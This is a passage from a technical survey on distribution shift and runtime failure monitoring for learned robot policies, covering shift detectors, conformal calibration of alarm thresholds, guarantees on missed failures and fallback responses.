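Training a classifier to tell source tasks from target tasks avoids this, but gives only a lower bound. If its accuracy is $A$ on new tasks, half of them from each distribution, the true total variation distance is at least $2A-1$. The distance may be large even if the classifier does no better than guessing. In the building where the source had odd-numbered corridors and the target even-numbered ones, a classifier that used only approximate location would do no better than guessing, although the distance is 1.

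### Detecting a shift from the policy's results

After deployment, the policy's own results are evidence about the target. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, raise an alarm when these results are too bad to be compatible with the source certificate. Let $\bar C$ be the certified upper limit on the average cost on the source, which is false with probability at most $\delta$. After $n$ target tasks with average cost $C'$, the increase in expected cost from source to target is at least

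$$C'-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}-\bar C$$

with confidence $1-\delta-\delta'$. If this number is positive, the detector reports a shift.

In their test, a robot arm had learned to grasp mugs with a certified failure probability of at most 10% at $\delta=0.01$. The total permitted error was 5%, which left $\delta'=0.04$. If the first three grasps of a new kind of object all fail, the formula gives $1-0.73-0.10=0.17$, so the detector reports a shift. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector reported a shift after four trials in simulation and three on the real robot.

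This kind of detector ignores changes that don't affect performance. In tests with a drone, two standard methods that look for unusual inputs also reacted to irrelevant changes. However, this detector can't raise an alarm until the policy performs badly. The drone's performance is scored as worse the closer it comes to an obstacle, so near misses count as evidence before there is a crash.

The detector can also report that the target is no worse than the source, or that the data are inconclusive. Reporting "no worse" takes far more data than raising an alarm. For example, if the certified lower limit on the source cost is 0.05 and $\delta'=0.04$, it takes 644 target tasks, even if none of them incurs any cost. Until the detector reports "no worse", the absence of an alarm does not extend the certificate to the target.

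The formula assumes that the number of tasks is fixed in advance, so checking it after every task increases the chance of a false alarm. The betting method solves this problem too. The engineer starts with a wealth of 1, multiplies it by 5 after every failure and by about 0.79 after every pass, and raises an alarm if it reaches 100. If at most 5% of tasks fail, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. Three failures at the start are enough to trigger the alarm, and if the failure rate has risen to 25%, the alarm comes after roughly 20 to 25 tasks on average.

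### Alarms during a run

Other monitors try to predict a failure early enough to prevent it. They compute a score at every step, such as how unfamiliar the camera image looks, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) monitors the robot for inconsistent behavior and lack of progress. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) flags transitions that differ from those in training, so its method suits tasks where the dynamics have changed.

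Engineers often set the threshold by conformal calibration on successful runs. They record the highest score in each of $n$ runs and use the largest of these scores as the threshold. A new successful run of the same kind exceeds it with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, so 99 calibration runs limit the false alarm rate to 1%.

**This calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures.** If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, calibration would still limit false alarms to 1%, but the monitor would miss 99% of failures. How many failures a monitor catches depends on how much the scores differ between failed and successful runs, which can't be estimated from successful runs alone.

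Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, state this limitation for their monitor, FIPER. It sounds an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are also unusually uncertain. They tested it on five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair, with three ways of setting the thresholds:

| Threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
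|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| Band that varies over time | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Separate quantile at each step | No | 91% | 35% |

The setting that catches failures best has no guarantee. Even with the guaranteed thresholds, the false alarm rate exceeded the intended 1–10%. One likely reason is that the test included successful runs under changed conditions that the guarantee does not cover, such as blocks of a different size. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated the monitor on the same runs, although their proof requires separate runs for each.

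*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) likewise found experimentally that a monitor calibrated on successful runs can detect new kinds of failure. The conformal guarantee does not imply this when the threshold comes from successes, even if the score was trained on failures. *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, learns from hand-marked moments of failure but still calibrates on successful runs from tasks it has seen.

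The same holds for *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), a monitor that predicts the result of the robot's next actions before the robot carries them out. In one simulated test, ReAP's alarm in failed runs came about a third of the way through on average, compared with 81% of the way through for FIPER, counting missed failures as alarms at the end of the run. FIPER was slightly more accurate. The average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it left alone was 81%, compared with 77% for ReAP. ReAP sounds an alarm if either its current or its predicted risk is too high, so if each threshold limits false alarms to 5%, the combined limit is 10%. FIPER requires both of its scores to be high, which keeps the limit at 5%.

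A calibrated threshold, like a policy's certificate, holds only for runs similar to those that produced it. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) took a monitor calibrated on source runs and tested it on a real robot that faced clutter, new objects and different lighting. They measured its F1 score, which is high when a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. For one policy, the monitor scored 0.41, while always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 because most runs failed. Adding runs with deliberately altered scenes and instructions to the training and calibration data raised the monitor's score to 0.54, still below 0.73. For a second policy, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

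### Limiting missed failures

To limit missed failures, the engineer has to calibrate on failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, do this for a driver warning system that predicts the distance to the nearest car. They collect dangerous situations and set the warning distance high enough to cover all of them. With 30 such situations, the system misses a new one with probability at most $1/31$, or about 3%. Poor predictions make the warning distance large and cause more false alarms, but the limit on missed dangers still holds.

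This guarantee, too, has no separate $\delta$. A fixed warning system would have to catch 90 out of 90 dangerous situations to show, with 99% confidence, that it misses at most 5% of them. Luo and colleagues also point out that misses may be correlated. This matters little to a driver who faces one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but a company with a large fleet could see many misses at once.

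*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) uses PAC-Bayes bounds to limit both missed failures and false alarms at a chosen confidence. It also explains why total error is a poor guide when failures are rare. In one example, where 12.5% of cases are failures, the predictor with the lowest total error never warns.

One predictor was trained on 20,000 simulated environments for a drone that stops and lands when it expects a crash. The drone needs half a second to stop, so the warning has to come ten steps ahead. The guaranteed upper bound on total error was 12.8% with randomly placed obstacles and 15.4% with obstacles hidden behind others. In 30 real flights, the predictor caught all 11 crashes that would have happened and gave three false alarms. With only 11 crashes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 34%,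 at 99% confidence. The guarantee holds only for new environments from the training distribution, so a single shift can invalidate both the policy's certificate and the predictor's.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

Stopping is the simplest response when it is safe. A drone can land and a warehouse robot can stand still, but a car on a motorway or an insulin pump can't safely switch off. Liu and colleagues also mention planning a new course of action, switching to a fallback strategy and asking a person for help.

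A fallback controller must be tested in the situations where alarms sound, which are often harder than ordinary starting conditions. Suppose the policy alone would fail in 20% of target runs, and the monitor catches 90% of these failures but also interrupts 10% of the good runs. The fallback controller then takes over in 26% of runs. If it fails in 5% of those, the total failure rate is $2\%+0.05\times 26\%=3.3\%$. The engineer can avoid estimating each of these numbers by testing the policy, monitor and fallback as one system. If this system passes all of 90 randomly sampled target tasks, the engineer can be 99% confident that its failure rate is at most 5%, however many failures the monitor misses.

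If the engineer knows what has changed, refusing some tasks can restore a guarantee without new tests. Suppose the target has many more tiled corridors but is otherwise like the source, where 10% are tiled. The operator can keep the robot out of tiled corridors, provided the robot can recognize one before entering it. The remaining target corridors then have the same distribution as the source's untiled ones, which make up 90% of the source. Even if every failure the certificate permits occurs in an untiled corridor, the failure rate there is at most $5\%/0.9\approx 5.6\%$.

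When the cause is unknown, or the refused tasks are the ones that matter, the engineer has to certify the policy again on tasks that were not used in any retraining. If the target is still changing, 90 tasks collected over a year may no longer represent it. The engineer then needs to collect the tasks quickly or add a shift budget for the change expected before the next certificate.
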